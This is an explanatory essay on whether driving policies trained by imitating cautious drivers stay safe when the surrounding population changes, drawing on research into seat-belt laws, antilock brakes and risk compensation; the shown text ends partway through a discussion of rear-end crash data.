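# Do policies copied from cautious agents stay safe when the surrounding population changes?

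## Copying cautious agents, and what can change around the copy

One way to make an AI system behave safely is to train it on recordings of careful people or other careful artificial agents. Those agents built good safety records among particular other actors, but the copy may have to work among different ones, such as newcomers, people who have adjusted to the copy, or further copies of it. Road-safety researchers have studied a human version of this problem since the 1970s, when they began to argue over whether safer cars change how people drive.

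### Training a driver on careful drivers

Suppose a company wants a program that drives a car. The program needs a policy, a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as how hard to brake when the car ahead slows or whether to go at a junction when someone else is approaching. In imitation learning, the company records demonstrators, the drivers whose behaviour it wants, and trains a policy to reproduce what they did, rather than writing the rule by hand.

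Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, as *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, and it amounts to ordinary supervised learning. The data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that the driver took in it. Training adjusts the policy π until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as

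L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all N recorded pairs. Crashes appear nowhere in the expression. A policy scores well by matching the driver, and it is safe only so far as the driver was safe and the match holds.

In selective imitation, the company discards most of its drivers' data before training and keeps only the data from the cautious ones. Something close to this happens in practice. Tesla and Waymo both use imitation learning, according to *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025). Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) reports that Tesla graded its video clips and trained only on those that resembled the driving of a "five-star Uber driver". In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) copied only the self-driving car in each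 recorded traffic scene, because its trajectory is typically of the highest quality.

Keeping only the drivers who had no crash barely favours careful ones, because crashes are rare. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses the general method of collecting runs, keeping those that ended well, and imitating the actions in them. Russo proves that if the copying is exact, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the old one. But the gain depends on how much the choice of action affected the success rate, and that effect is small when accidents are rare. In an invented example, half of all drivers brake early when someone merges close in front and crash once in 10,000 times, while the other half brake late and crash once in 1,000. If every recording that ends in a crash is discarded, early braking makes up 50.02% of the rest, up from 50%. A company that wants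 the early brakers therefore has to identify them by their driving style, as Tesla's graders did.

Some drivers with clean records were also lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a simple gambling game in which imitating the runs with good outcomes fails even with infinite data, because chance, not the player's choice, produced those outcomes. A copy, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". Much of a driver's luck comes from other people, such as the motorist behind who braked in time or the pedestrian who waited. Russo's proof assumes that the probabilities of what happens next, given a situation and an action, stay the same. Other road users affect those probabilities, so the guarantee no longer applies when they are replaced or change their habits.

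### Actions and reasons

A careful driver slows near a school because children may run out. A recording of the drive contains the slowing and whatever was in view, which may include other cars slowing, since local drivers also know about the school. A policy trained to copy the driver could fit the recording perfectly by slowing whenever the cars around it slow. Among drivers who don't know the street and don't slow, that policy would pass the school at full speed.

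*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the general failure, in which a cloned policy can predict an expert's actions well, even on held-out recordings, while relying on features that did not influence the expert. The error appears when the clone starts acting, because its own actions change which features occur together. In the school example, the trigger is instead a change in the agents around the clone.

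Inverse reinforcement learning aims to copy the expert's reasons instead. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) explains that the method uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, a numerical score for what the expert was trying to achieve, and then trains a policy to maximise that score. Such a policy could in principle find the right action in a situation the expert never met. But behaviour often fits several reasons equally well. A driver may leave a long gap to the car in front out of fear of a crash, dislike of hard braking, or lack of hurry, and drivers with these motives would react differently once other people started to fill the gap.

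People seem to pay attention to reasons when they choose whom to copy. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), 150 adults in the UK played an online game in which they collected coloured gems worth different numbers of points. Participants watched simulated agents, only some of which shared their values for the gems. When the game then hid the gems' locations, 63 of 72 participants took a path closer to that of the agent that shared their values. Most also followed that agent when all the gems were new and of unknown value (50 of 72 on one level and 55 on the next). The other 78 participants chose between two unfamiliar agents, with only indirect evidence of which one shared their values. Of these, 52 chose correctly on the first level, but only 41 did on the second, which is no better than chance. Two weaknesses of the experiment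 are that 53 participants mentioned choosing at random and that some may have thought the agents differed in skill, despite instructions to the contrary.

The same paper lists cruder rules that people and animals use, such as copying whoever gets the highest payoff, or whoever is older, higher in rank or more familiar. Most models in evolutionary game theory also represent imitation as copying more successful peers, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). The question of whom to copy has received less attention for machines. Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that imitation learning usually assumes a single demonstrator, and *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) finds only a few works on whom to imitate and when. It discusses choosing a teacher by how much progress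 the teacher can bring the learner, weighed against the burden of asking for a demonstration. None of these rules takes account of which other agents were present when the demonstrator did well.

### How the surrounding population enters the harm

To see why the company matters, sort everything that can happen to a car into kinds of encounter: a pedestrian steps out, the car ahead brakes, another driver merges. Let f(k) be how often an encounter of kind k occurs, and h(k) the average harm the policy produces each time. Then

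expected harm = Σ f(k) × h(k),

with the sum over all kinds of encounter. The policy determines h, and the surrounding population largely determines f. For this split to work, the kinds have to be fine enough. A gentle merge and a merge with a metre to spare must count as different kinds, or else a more aggressive population would change h as well.

In an invented example, a driving policy crashes once per 10,000 cut-ins (merges close in front of the car) and never otherwise. If 1% of encounters are cut-ins, a million encounters include 10,000 of them, and the policy crashes once on average. In a city where 20% are cut-ins, it averages 20 crashes per million encounters, although the policy has not changed and copies its demonstrators exactly as well as before.

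The frequencies can change because the policy encounters different actors. For example, the company might train its policy in a quiet suburb and sell it in a dense city, or a delivery firm with hurried drivers might open nearby. This is the easiest change to deal with, since someone can count cut-ins on the new streets before the launch and scale the risk estimate accordingly.

They can also move because actors respond to the policy. Drivers discover that the cautious car always makes room, and begin to merge in front of it on purpose. The frequency is now itself a function of the policy, f(k, π), and a count taken before the launch will miss the response. If cut-ins rise from 1% to 5%, the policy in the example has 5 crashes per million encounters, four of which its own caution has brought about. The careful human whom it copies may never have provoked anything of the kind. One polite driver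 among thousands of strangers is not worth learning about, while a fleet of identical, recognisable cars may be. (Game theory has separate measures for the two situations: the value gap for a population that behaves as before, the regret gap for one that can adjust.)

Copies of the policy can also become common. If they make up a share s of the traffic and cars meet at random, a fraction s² of two-car meetings are between two copies. That is one meeting in 10,000 when the share is 1%, and one in four when it is half. Two copies that each wait for the other to go first can block a junction that either would have cleared if it had met a human driver. Copies can also make one another safer. If they never cut in, the 1% rate of cut-ins in the example falls to 0.5% when half the cars are copies, and crashes per encounter also fall by half. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*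 (2024) states the general point that, in population games, the payoff of a behaviour depends on the current mix of the population, which changes over time.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested driving policies among copies of themselves and among replayed human road users, on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. A policy that had learned only by driving among copies of itself had a collision rate of 1.0% among copies and 2.7% among replayed humans. When the researchers also kept it close to a clone of 30 minutes of human driving, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. A rival policy that had learned from 52 days of recordings collided more often among copies (6.1%) than among replayed humans (4.4%). The change in surrounding road users probably doesn't fully explain this reversal, because in the test among copies the policy steers every road user instead of one car, and the rival policy left the road in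 53.5% of cases there, against 1.1% among replayed humans. The replayed humans also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so the test measures the effect of meeting different road users but not of their responses to the car. *SAFER* (2026) raises the same objection to training methods that assume an unreactive world, since they leave out the interactions that matter for safety.

### Encounters missing from the demonstrations

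The formula requires a value of h for every kind of encounter. If the demonstrations contain no example of an encounter, its value is unknown, however good the copy is elsewhere. Belkhale and colleagues bound how far the copy's actions can differ from the demonstrator's. Good training keeps the difference below a small number β in situations the demonstrator visits, but the corresponding term has no limit in all other situations. The important factor is therefore coverage, the extent to which the demonstrations include the situations the copy will meet in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that low error on the recordings does not guarantee success in operation.

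A cloned policy can behave well in situations its demonstrations did not cover. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned a driving simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of driving on empty roads. The clone then drove by itself for hours without a collision. It also managed a town that was not in its recordings, and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, which no demonstration had shown. Kieto reports these as observations, not logged measurements, and adds that they don't cover traffic or pedestrians, because there were none. In the formula, h looks close to zero for lane keeping and is unknown for cut-ins. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows one way a cloned driver can fail in traffic. Its clone kept its speed behind a car that was slowing to a stop and ran into it, which the paper attributes to the rarity of such moments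 in the training data.

Choosing only cautious demonstrators tends to make the training data cover fewer situations. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) observes that an expert rarely comes close to breaking a rule, so the expert's logs give a model few if any examples of such moments. *SAFER* notes that demonstrations without mistakes also contain no corrections. The copy's own small errors can lead it into situations missing from the data. Kieto cites a classic result that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of decisions, and the simulated car makes 1,200 decisions a minute. A change in the surrounding population can also put the copy in such situations, even if it makes no errors.

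Sonmez and colleagues widen coverage by also imitating the vehicles around the recording car, favoring those that turn the most. With a tenth of the original dataset, their planner performed about as well as one trained on all of it. The drawback is that this method selects demonstrators that are informative but not necessarily careful.

### Risk compensation and response by others

Road-safety research has terms for behaviour that changes when safety changes. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels, or is, better protected, as when a motorist speeds up after buckling a seat belt. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, give people who take more risks when they use protective equipment as the typical case. Response by others is a change in how other actors behave towards an agent because of its caution or protection,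 as when a motorist leaves a cyclist less room because the cyclist wears a helmet.

The distinction matters for a learned policy because a trained copy does not compensate if nobody alters its settings. It brakes in a given situation as it did when training ended, because it has no feeling of safety that could lead it to take more risks. The people around it can still respond. A pedestrian who steps out because the car is sure to stop may also feel protected, but this counts as response by others because the car's caution prompted it.

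Traffic researchers faced this problem long before anyone trained a policy to copy drivers. On the website Science Serving Society, Leonard Evans distinguishes the change in safety that engineers expect if road users behave exactly as before from the change that actually follows. If engineers calculate that a new guardrail cuts a driver's risk of death on impact by 10%, that figure holds only if drivers approach the new rail as they did the old one. Researchers have disputed how much the expected and actual changes differ since 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers' reactions had cancelled the whole benefit of American car-safety rules.

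Evidence of this kind can show whether people adapt to one another's protection and caution, in which direction, and when they don't. It is directly relevant to learned policies because many of the actors around a driverless car are the same drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. It cannot show how large the effect would be for an AI system, because a copied policy changes how a whole fleet behaves, in a way that others can learn and test, while a seat belt changes what a crash does to one person. Even among humans, the size of the effect for one safety measure can't be assumed for another. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 study of Israeli police records, cites one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet and women did not.

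## Seat-belt laws: did protected drivers endanger others?

The rules that Peltzman studied date from 1966 and required American cars to have seat belts and other safety devices, such as padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that 20% more people would die on the roads each year without the rules. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) and a shorter article, Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled this benefit by taking more risks.

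The reasoning assumes a driver who wants to arrive sooner but knows that speed raises the chance of a crash. The driver settles on a speed beyond which the time saved would no longer justify the added danger. A belt makes a crash less harmful to the person wearing it, so a driver who weighs time against danger will go somewhat faster. Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, recounts that Peltzman called what the driver gains "driving intensity" and held that safety devices reduce the expected injury that comes with it. Crashes then become more frequent, which increases the danger to pedestrians and cyclists, who have no belts to protect them.

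If, for example, a belt halved a driver's chance of dying in a crash but belted drivers crashed 20% more often, a driver's overall risk of death would fall by 40% while a pedestrian's would rise by 20%. So if belts make people drive worse, deaths among people outside cars should rise as more drivers buckle up. Deaths inside cars are not a clear test of this, because they reflect both the belt's protection and any change in driving.

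Peltzman's own evidence was indirect. He related death rates from 1947 to 1965 to driving speed, alcohol consumption, young people's driving, income and a few other factors. He then used that relation to predict deaths from 1966 to 1972, attributed any difference between predicted and actual deaths to the regulations, and found almost no difference. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), Peltzman recalled that a research assistant had looked for a benefit from belts and couldn't find one, and that the drivers' response emerged as an explanation only after further investigation. The explanation therefore came after the null result, although Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the underlying idea to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber.

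Critics attacked Peltzman's statistics. Streff cites the objection that Peltzman's explanatory factors moved together over time, which makes estimates of their separate effects unreliable. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to the stand-ins for risky driving. Robertson replaced them, allowed for the growing role of motorcycles, and found with the same kind of model that regulation had saved lives.

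In 1982 the psychologist G. J. S. Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's. In Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, so a safety device can have only a temporary effect. Leonard Evans disputed this with figures that Streff reports. On rural American interstates, deaths per billion hours of driving fell from 19.1 in 1972 to 10.3 in 1974, after the fuel crisis and a lower speed limit, and they did not climb back. That counts against a fixed target, but drivers could still offset part of a device's benefit.

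### Who wore a belt before the law required it

Cars had belts for years before most American drivers had to wear them. In the state records Cohen and Einav collected for *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), belt use averaged 30% in states without a law. The people who chose to buckle up differed from other drivers. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) measured the gaps between cars on a Detroit freeway. Drivers without belts followed the car ahead more closely than belted drivers, and more often left a gap of a second or less.

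Comparing wearers with non-wearers mixes the effect of the belt with the habits of the wearer. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as other drivers, and a belt halves the chance of dying in a crash. If only the careful drivers buckle up, wearers die at a quarter of the rate of non-wearers, and the belt appears to prevent 75% of deaths. A law that makes the remaining drivers buckle up will cut their deaths by only 50%, even if they drive as before. Someone who expected 75% might wrongly attribute the shortfall to risk compensation.

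Selection can also make belts look harmful. People buckle up more when the roads are dangerous, for instance in bad weather, and more people die on dangerous roads. Cohen and Einav think this explains why several earlier studies found more deaths where more people wore belts.

### What happened when states passed belt laws

New York's belt law took effect in December 1984, and over the next 13 years every other state except New Hampshire passed one. Police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt if the law allows primary enforcement, but under secondary enforcement they can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. Cohen and Einav found that secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22.

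Cohen and Einav followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 and analysed deaths in three ways. The simplest analysis compares states with high and low belt use, adjusting for income, speed limits and other recorded differences. The second compares each state with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences in how dangerous the states' roads are. The third and most careful does the same but also uses the laws as instruments, meaning that it considers only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. This works if the laws affected deaths only through belt use and if their timing was unrelated to trends in deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing depended on crowded legislative agendas and disputes about individual rights, and they found no sign that earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state would act.

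The table gives the percentage change in deaths per vehicle mile associated with a 1% rise in belt use.

| Analysis | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between states | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Only changes due to belt laws | −0.13 | −0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The bottom row shows fewer deaths inside cars and no clear change outside them, so Cohen and Einav report no significant support for compensation. They got the same result when they counted only pedestrians and when they used the number of accidents in 17 states, although police records of accidents are patchy. The top row alone would suggest that belts increase deaths both inside and outside cars.

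The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a moderate one. At the top of the 95% range around Cohen and Einav's estimates, added deaths outside cars would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved inside them when the model uses percentages, and about two-fifths when it uses absolute numbers. These figures are hard to reconcile with Peltzman's complete offset, but they don't exclude a partial one. Cohen and Einav also had no data on how much people walked or cycled. If pedestrians avoided roads where drivers had become more reckless, deaths outside cars could stay flat while driving got worse.

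One of Cohen and Einav's results points the other way. When they related deaths directly to the laws and left out belt use, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars in the percentage version of the model. They could not explain this. They doubted that compensation was the cause, because the increase disappeared in the other version and did not fit their results for belt use.

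Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these findings and added 22 years of data, to 2019. The older method partly compares states that have just passed a law with states that passed one earlier, which are a poor baseline if a law's effect grows over time. They therefore also used a newer estimator, which compares states that passed a law with states that never passed that type of law. Across their models, primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, while secondary laws had a smaller effect that sometimes disappeared.

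For people outside cars, the main models show no effect of any type of law, and the unexplained increase under primary laws is no longer significant once the data run to 2019. Anderson and colleagues report exceptions in footnotes. When they gave more weight to populous states, switching from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four models, which they call consistent with risk compensation. In one further model, secondary laws were associated with more such deaths. The population-weighted result deserves some attention because it is closer to what happened to the average American than a calculation that counts Wyoming as much as California. But if belts were the cause, one would expect a larger increase in states that went straight to primary enforcement, because those laws added 22 points to belt use and the switches added only about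 13. Anderson and colleagues report no such increase in the weighted models.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, see signs of a behavioural response in another comparison. Crash tests and police crash reports suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10%. They attribute the gap to careful people choosing belts and to drivers adapting, though they acknowledge that the studies measure different things. Much of the gap comes from that difference, because a primary law moves only about 22 drivers in 100 from unbelted to belted. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45% and everyone crashes equally often, a rise in use from 30% to 52% should reduce deaths inside cars by about 11%. The observed reduction of 5 to 9% is not far below that. Riskier driving could explain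 the rest, but it could also be that the most reckless drivers tend to buckle up last.

Evidence from Italy is more favourable to Peltzman. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied the introduction of a licence from which drivers lose points for each offence. Accidents fell overall, but drivers complied mainly by wearing belts, and the study found offsetting effects on driving intensity and on deaths outside cars. Part of the proposed explanation is that drivers can lose only a limited number of points, so they avoid losing them over belts, which are little trouble to wear, and risk them on offences that bring more benefit, such as speeding. Such drivers might speed more without feeling any safer, so the Italian figures do not isolate the effect of the belt itself.

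### The same drivers with and without a belt

If drivers compensate for wearing a belt by driving less carefully, death counts will show it only if it kills a noticeable number of people. Experimenters can instead watch the same person drive with and without a belt, which also avoids comparing people who choose to wear belts with people who don't.

Streff had 56 students drive a go-kart with a safety harness around a small clay oval, in two rounds of 15 laps. He randomly assigned who wore the harness in each round. In the first round, belted and unbelted students drove about equally fast. Students tended to drive faster in the second, but those who had just put the harness on sped up more than those who had worn it throughout. Students who took it off felt less safe, yet they did not slow down. Streff concludes that people compensate only when they can compare how it feels to drive with and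 without protection, which would explain why studies that compare belted drivers with unbelted ones tend to find no compensation.

This is thin evidence. The students who buckled up midway were the slowest group in the first round, so they had the most room to speed up. Their gain in speed did not differ significantly from that of students who never wore the harness. No one else was on the track, so the study could not test whether protected drivers endanger others.

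In *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, Janssen (1994) tested whether selection or adaptation explained why the Dutch belt law had saved fewer lives than expected. People drove an instrumented car for just over 100 km on motorways. Habitual non-wearers made the trip twice, once with a belt and once without. Habitual wearers drove only with a belt, because it was hard to persuade them to take it off. A Dutch summary by Levelt (1992), in *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers*, gives median speeds of 108.3 km/h for wearers, 112.3 for non-wearers without a belt, and 115.0 for the same non-wearers with one. Both explanations were therefore partly right, since non-wearers already drove faster than wearers (selection) and drove faster still with a belt (adaptation). The belt's effect is 2.7 km/h using medians and 1.2 km/h using means.

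The effect persisted over the following year, when Janssen retested the non-wearers who had promised to use a belt from then on. Compared with non-wearers who kept driving unbelted, they drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and stopped nearer to an obstacle. They did not report feeling safer, which counts against the theory that drivers change their behaviour because they feel safer.

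Janssen also ran a computer game in which players repeatedly chose a speed, lost money for time on the road, and lost more if they crashed. After 100 rounds, the game halved the chance of a crash at every speed. Players who knew about the change returned to their old level of risk almost at once, while those who didn't took about 200 rounds. Both groups compensated completely, but a crash in the game cost them only money. Levelt says the game is so far from real traffic that it shows at most that such decisions are possible.

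The road experiment and the state data can both be right. In the game, Janssen let the chance of a crash grow with the cube of speed and the damage with its square. If real roads work similarly, the extra speed of non-wearers who buckle up would raise the harm they can be expected to cause by about 5 to 13%. A primary law gets only about 22 more drivers in 100 to wear belts, so harm to people outside cars would rise by about 1 to 3%. Cohen and Einav's estimate of how primary laws affect deaths among people outside cars has a margin of about eight percentage points in either direction, so an increase this small could easily go undetected. It would also be far too small to cancel the benefit of the belts.

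### Copying a marker of caution

A company that practises selective imitation has to decide which demonstrators are cautious, and it will usually rely on a visible marker, such as seat-belt use. Such a marker can fail when people gain another reason to show it. Suppose half of all drivers are careful. Before a belt law, 50% of careful drivers and 10% of the others wear belts, so 83% of belt wearers are careful. After the law, 95% of careful drivers and 85% of the others wear them, so only 53% of wearers are careful, barely more than in the whole population. A company that keeps recordings of belted drivers therefore gets a good set of demonstrators before the law and a nearly random set after it, even though its selection rule hasn't changed. Gentle braking could become less informative in the same way if drivers learn that an insurer or employer rewards it.

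Injury records can mislead in a related way, because a driver with few injuries may be careful, or may be careless in a well-protected car. If the company copies the careless driver's policy into a delivery robot with no passengers, the car's protection no longer matters, but the carelessness still endangers pedestrians. Crash records can instead make careful drivers look dangerous, as in the top row of the table. People take more precautions in bad conditions, so long following gaps may be overrepresented in recordings from icy roads, where crashes are common. A company that compared crash rates without accounting for conditions might discard its most careful demonstrators.

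A policy can also learn a sign of careful driving without the habit behind it, such as braking gently without looking far ahead. This was probably less of a risk for Tesla, whose graders judged whole clips of driving, than for a company that filters by a single number.

The belt laws helped researchers because they changed belt use for reasons unrelated to each driver's character. A company could create a similar comparison by asking a random half of its drivers to leave longer gaps, then counting near misses in both groups. That would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the sort of person who leaves one, but only for the traffic in which the drivers were tested.

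### When compensation is full, partial or absent

A copied policy does not compensate for its own safety, but the company that owns it can, by sending it onto harder roads or selling it more widely. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, offers a small model of such a choice, with an AI developer as the example. The developer takes the amount of safety work S as given and chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it is deployed. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the developer values at zero, or it doesn't, in which case the developer gets C + k. The constant k is the value of having no AI at all, compared with the catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer maximises

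(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or C = 0 if S − k is negative. Once the developer has begun to deploy, it adds one unit of capability for each additional unit of safety work. The effect on the danger depends on k.

If k is zero, compensation is full, and the chance of survival is 1/e, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, compensation is partial and safety work helps. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical. In that case, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, because it makes deploying dangerous AI worthwhile. With k = 1 and one unit of safety work (S = 1), the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. With S = 2, it deploys one unit and the chance of survival is 61%. With S = 4, it deploys three and the chance is 47%.

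These results assume that the developer can always gain by pushing further. If it gains nothing by raising C above 3, increasing S from 4 to 10 causes no compensating rise in C, and the chance of survival goes from 47% to 74%. Trammell gives the example of aviation. Early safety improvements made flying attractive enough that people began to fly, and some died in crashes, while later improvements mostly made each flight safer. He expects compensation to be partial in most real cases and notes that it may take time to appear. He takes no position on how large it would be for AI.

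The evidence on roads seems to fit well with the idea that drivers can gain only so much from extra risk. Trammell cites research that found strong compensation in American stock-car racing, where a little more speed can win the race. An ordinary motorist gains a few minutes at most, and speed limits, fuel costs and traffic limit speed whether or not the driver wears a belt. Belts also do nothing until a crash, whereas antilock brakes improve how the car handles beforehand, so drivers have more reason to adapt to them.

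## Antilock brakes: the taxi experiments and the rear-end crashes

A driver who stamps on ordinary brakes on a wet road can lock the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead no matter how the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Antilock brakes sense when a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal, and can steer around an obstacle while braking.

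Antilock brakes worked very well on test tracks. Between 1988 and 1991 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, tested 14 vehicles with the system switched on and off. Kahane and Dang (2009) report in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that no vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line emergency stops with the system on. With it off, vehicles swung out of line in 106 of 276 stops on wet asphalt or concrete. The system typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels push up a ridge of stones that slows the car.

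A German study of past crashes predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10 to 15% if every car had antilock brakes. The prediction assumes that people would drive the same way, but a driver who has stopped easily on a wet road may decide not to slow down so early next time.

### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

In the early 1980s a German team that included Aschenbrenner and Biehl used Munich taxis to test whether drivers would adapt in this way. They hypothesized, based on Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that antilock brakes can't reduce crashes in the long run. They chose antilock brakes because few cars had them yet and they had done well in tests. The team randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them, so that careful drivers would not end up mainly in the cars that had them.

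The researchers compared the two groups' crashes from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they measured how the taxis accelerated and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes. They found no overall difference in crash rates, although the two groups had different types of crashes. They named six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because the car felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes worked in certain conditions.

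In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), Evans stopped short of concluding from the equal crash rates that drivers had fully compensated for the brakes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause in Munich were less severe than the ones they seemed to prevent, so total harm may well have fallen. Evans also judged the study too imprecise to detect a small benefit, such as the 2% fall in all crashes that American data suggested. The difference in crash types does not prove that drivers adapted, because brakes that shorten stops and let people steer would change the mix of crashes even if everyone drove as before.

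For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. The researchers expected drivers to compensate more for antilock brakes, which are meant to prevent crashes, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead at an average of 2.2 seconds, against 2.8 seconds for the others, according to a review by the Belgian road-safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006). At 80 km/h, the difference is about 13 metres.

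The taxis with antilock brakes did not go faster, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed. Their drivers changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, but other differences between the drivers or the cars could explain that. Such differences could also explain the headway result, because nobody assigned these taxis at random and drivers who like to follow closely may have preferred the cars with antilock brakes.

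### Whether drivers speed up

Evans argued that drivers must go faster on average when they have antilock brakes. Evans had asked a few hundred people, at talks and among acquaintances, whether the brakes had changed their driving. None was confident of ever having slowed down because of them, and many said they sometimes drove faster. If some people speed up and nobody slows down, average speed has to rise, though perhaps very little.

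Speeding convictions in Oregon were consistent with this. Relative to their other convictions, owners of cars with antilock brakes had 18% more speeding convictions (standard error 10 percentage points) than owners of the previous year's models without the brakes. Evans warned against relying on this figure, because people with newer cars may drive differently regardless of their brakes.

Drivers could also speed up without knowing that their cars have antilock brakes. A driver who skids on snow learns to take more care. If antilock brakes prevent the skid, the driver doesn't learn this and, Evans suggests, may approach the next snowy stretch slightly faster. A copied policy could likewise become less cautious over time if its company kept retraining it on the fleet's recent drives and counted every stop without a skid as a success.

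In one test-track experiment, drivers who had been told the benefits of antilock brakes and had practised using them drove faster, braked later and pressed the pedal harder than drivers with ordinary brakes. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) examined whether people did the same on public roads. They measured the speed of passing cars at four sites in Ohio and used licence plates to identify those with antilock brakes. They found no significant difference in speed on wet or dry roads. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at all four sites, which would happen by chance about one time in 16.

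In a second study, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent drivers six cars fitted with recording equipment. Each driver had a car for two months, with antilock brakes in one month and without them in the other. Speed, following distance, acceleration and lane changes did not differ significantly between months. The same measurements did differ between age groups, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences in driving.

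This is better evidence than the Norwegian comparison because it compares each driver with themselves. A month may still be too short for people to adapt. Antilock brakes rarely activate in ordinary driving, and a 1998 NHTSA telephone survey found that many people did not know what the brakes did or whether their own car had them. Taxi drivers, who spend all day on the road, and volunteers who have just practised hard stops have more chance to learn what the brakes can do.

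Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, report a much stronger response. They analysed five years of data on Washington State drivers, starting in 1992, and found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. Mannering told Purdue News that changes in drivers' behaviour cancelled the modest benefits of both. But these drivers chose their own cars, and the finding does not separate the effect of the brakes from that of the airbags.

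Antilock brakes may fail to reduce accidents for reasons other than risk-taking. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found an increase in accidents among older men and women who drove cars with antilock brakes. It concluded that part of the population could not benefit from the system even if they knew about it, and suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use it.

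### Striking and being struck on wet roads

Most of these studies concern what the driver with the better brakes does. In 1996 Evans, who worked for General Motors, and Peter Gerrish examined how often a car with antilock brakes hits the car ahead and how often the car behind hits it, which also depend on the neighbouring cars. They used police crash records from five states for 1992 and 1993, and looked at seven General Motors models that had no antilock brakes in their 1991 version and had them as standard in 1992.

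Evans illustrates the method with crashes on wet roads in Texas.

| Cars | Hit the car ahead | Hit by the car behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, 1992, with antilock brakes | 44 | 75 | 0.59 |
| Same models, 1991, without | 151 | 108 | 1.40 |
| 1992 cars in general | 1,703 | 2,130 | 0.80 |
| 1991 cars in general | 2,345 | 2,626 | 0.89 |

Dividing 0.59 by 1.40 gives 0.42, so relative to how often they were hit from behind, cars with antilock brakes ran into the car ahead less than half as often as cars without them. This comparison doesn't require knowing how far each group drove, because more driving would raise the counts of both kinds of crash.

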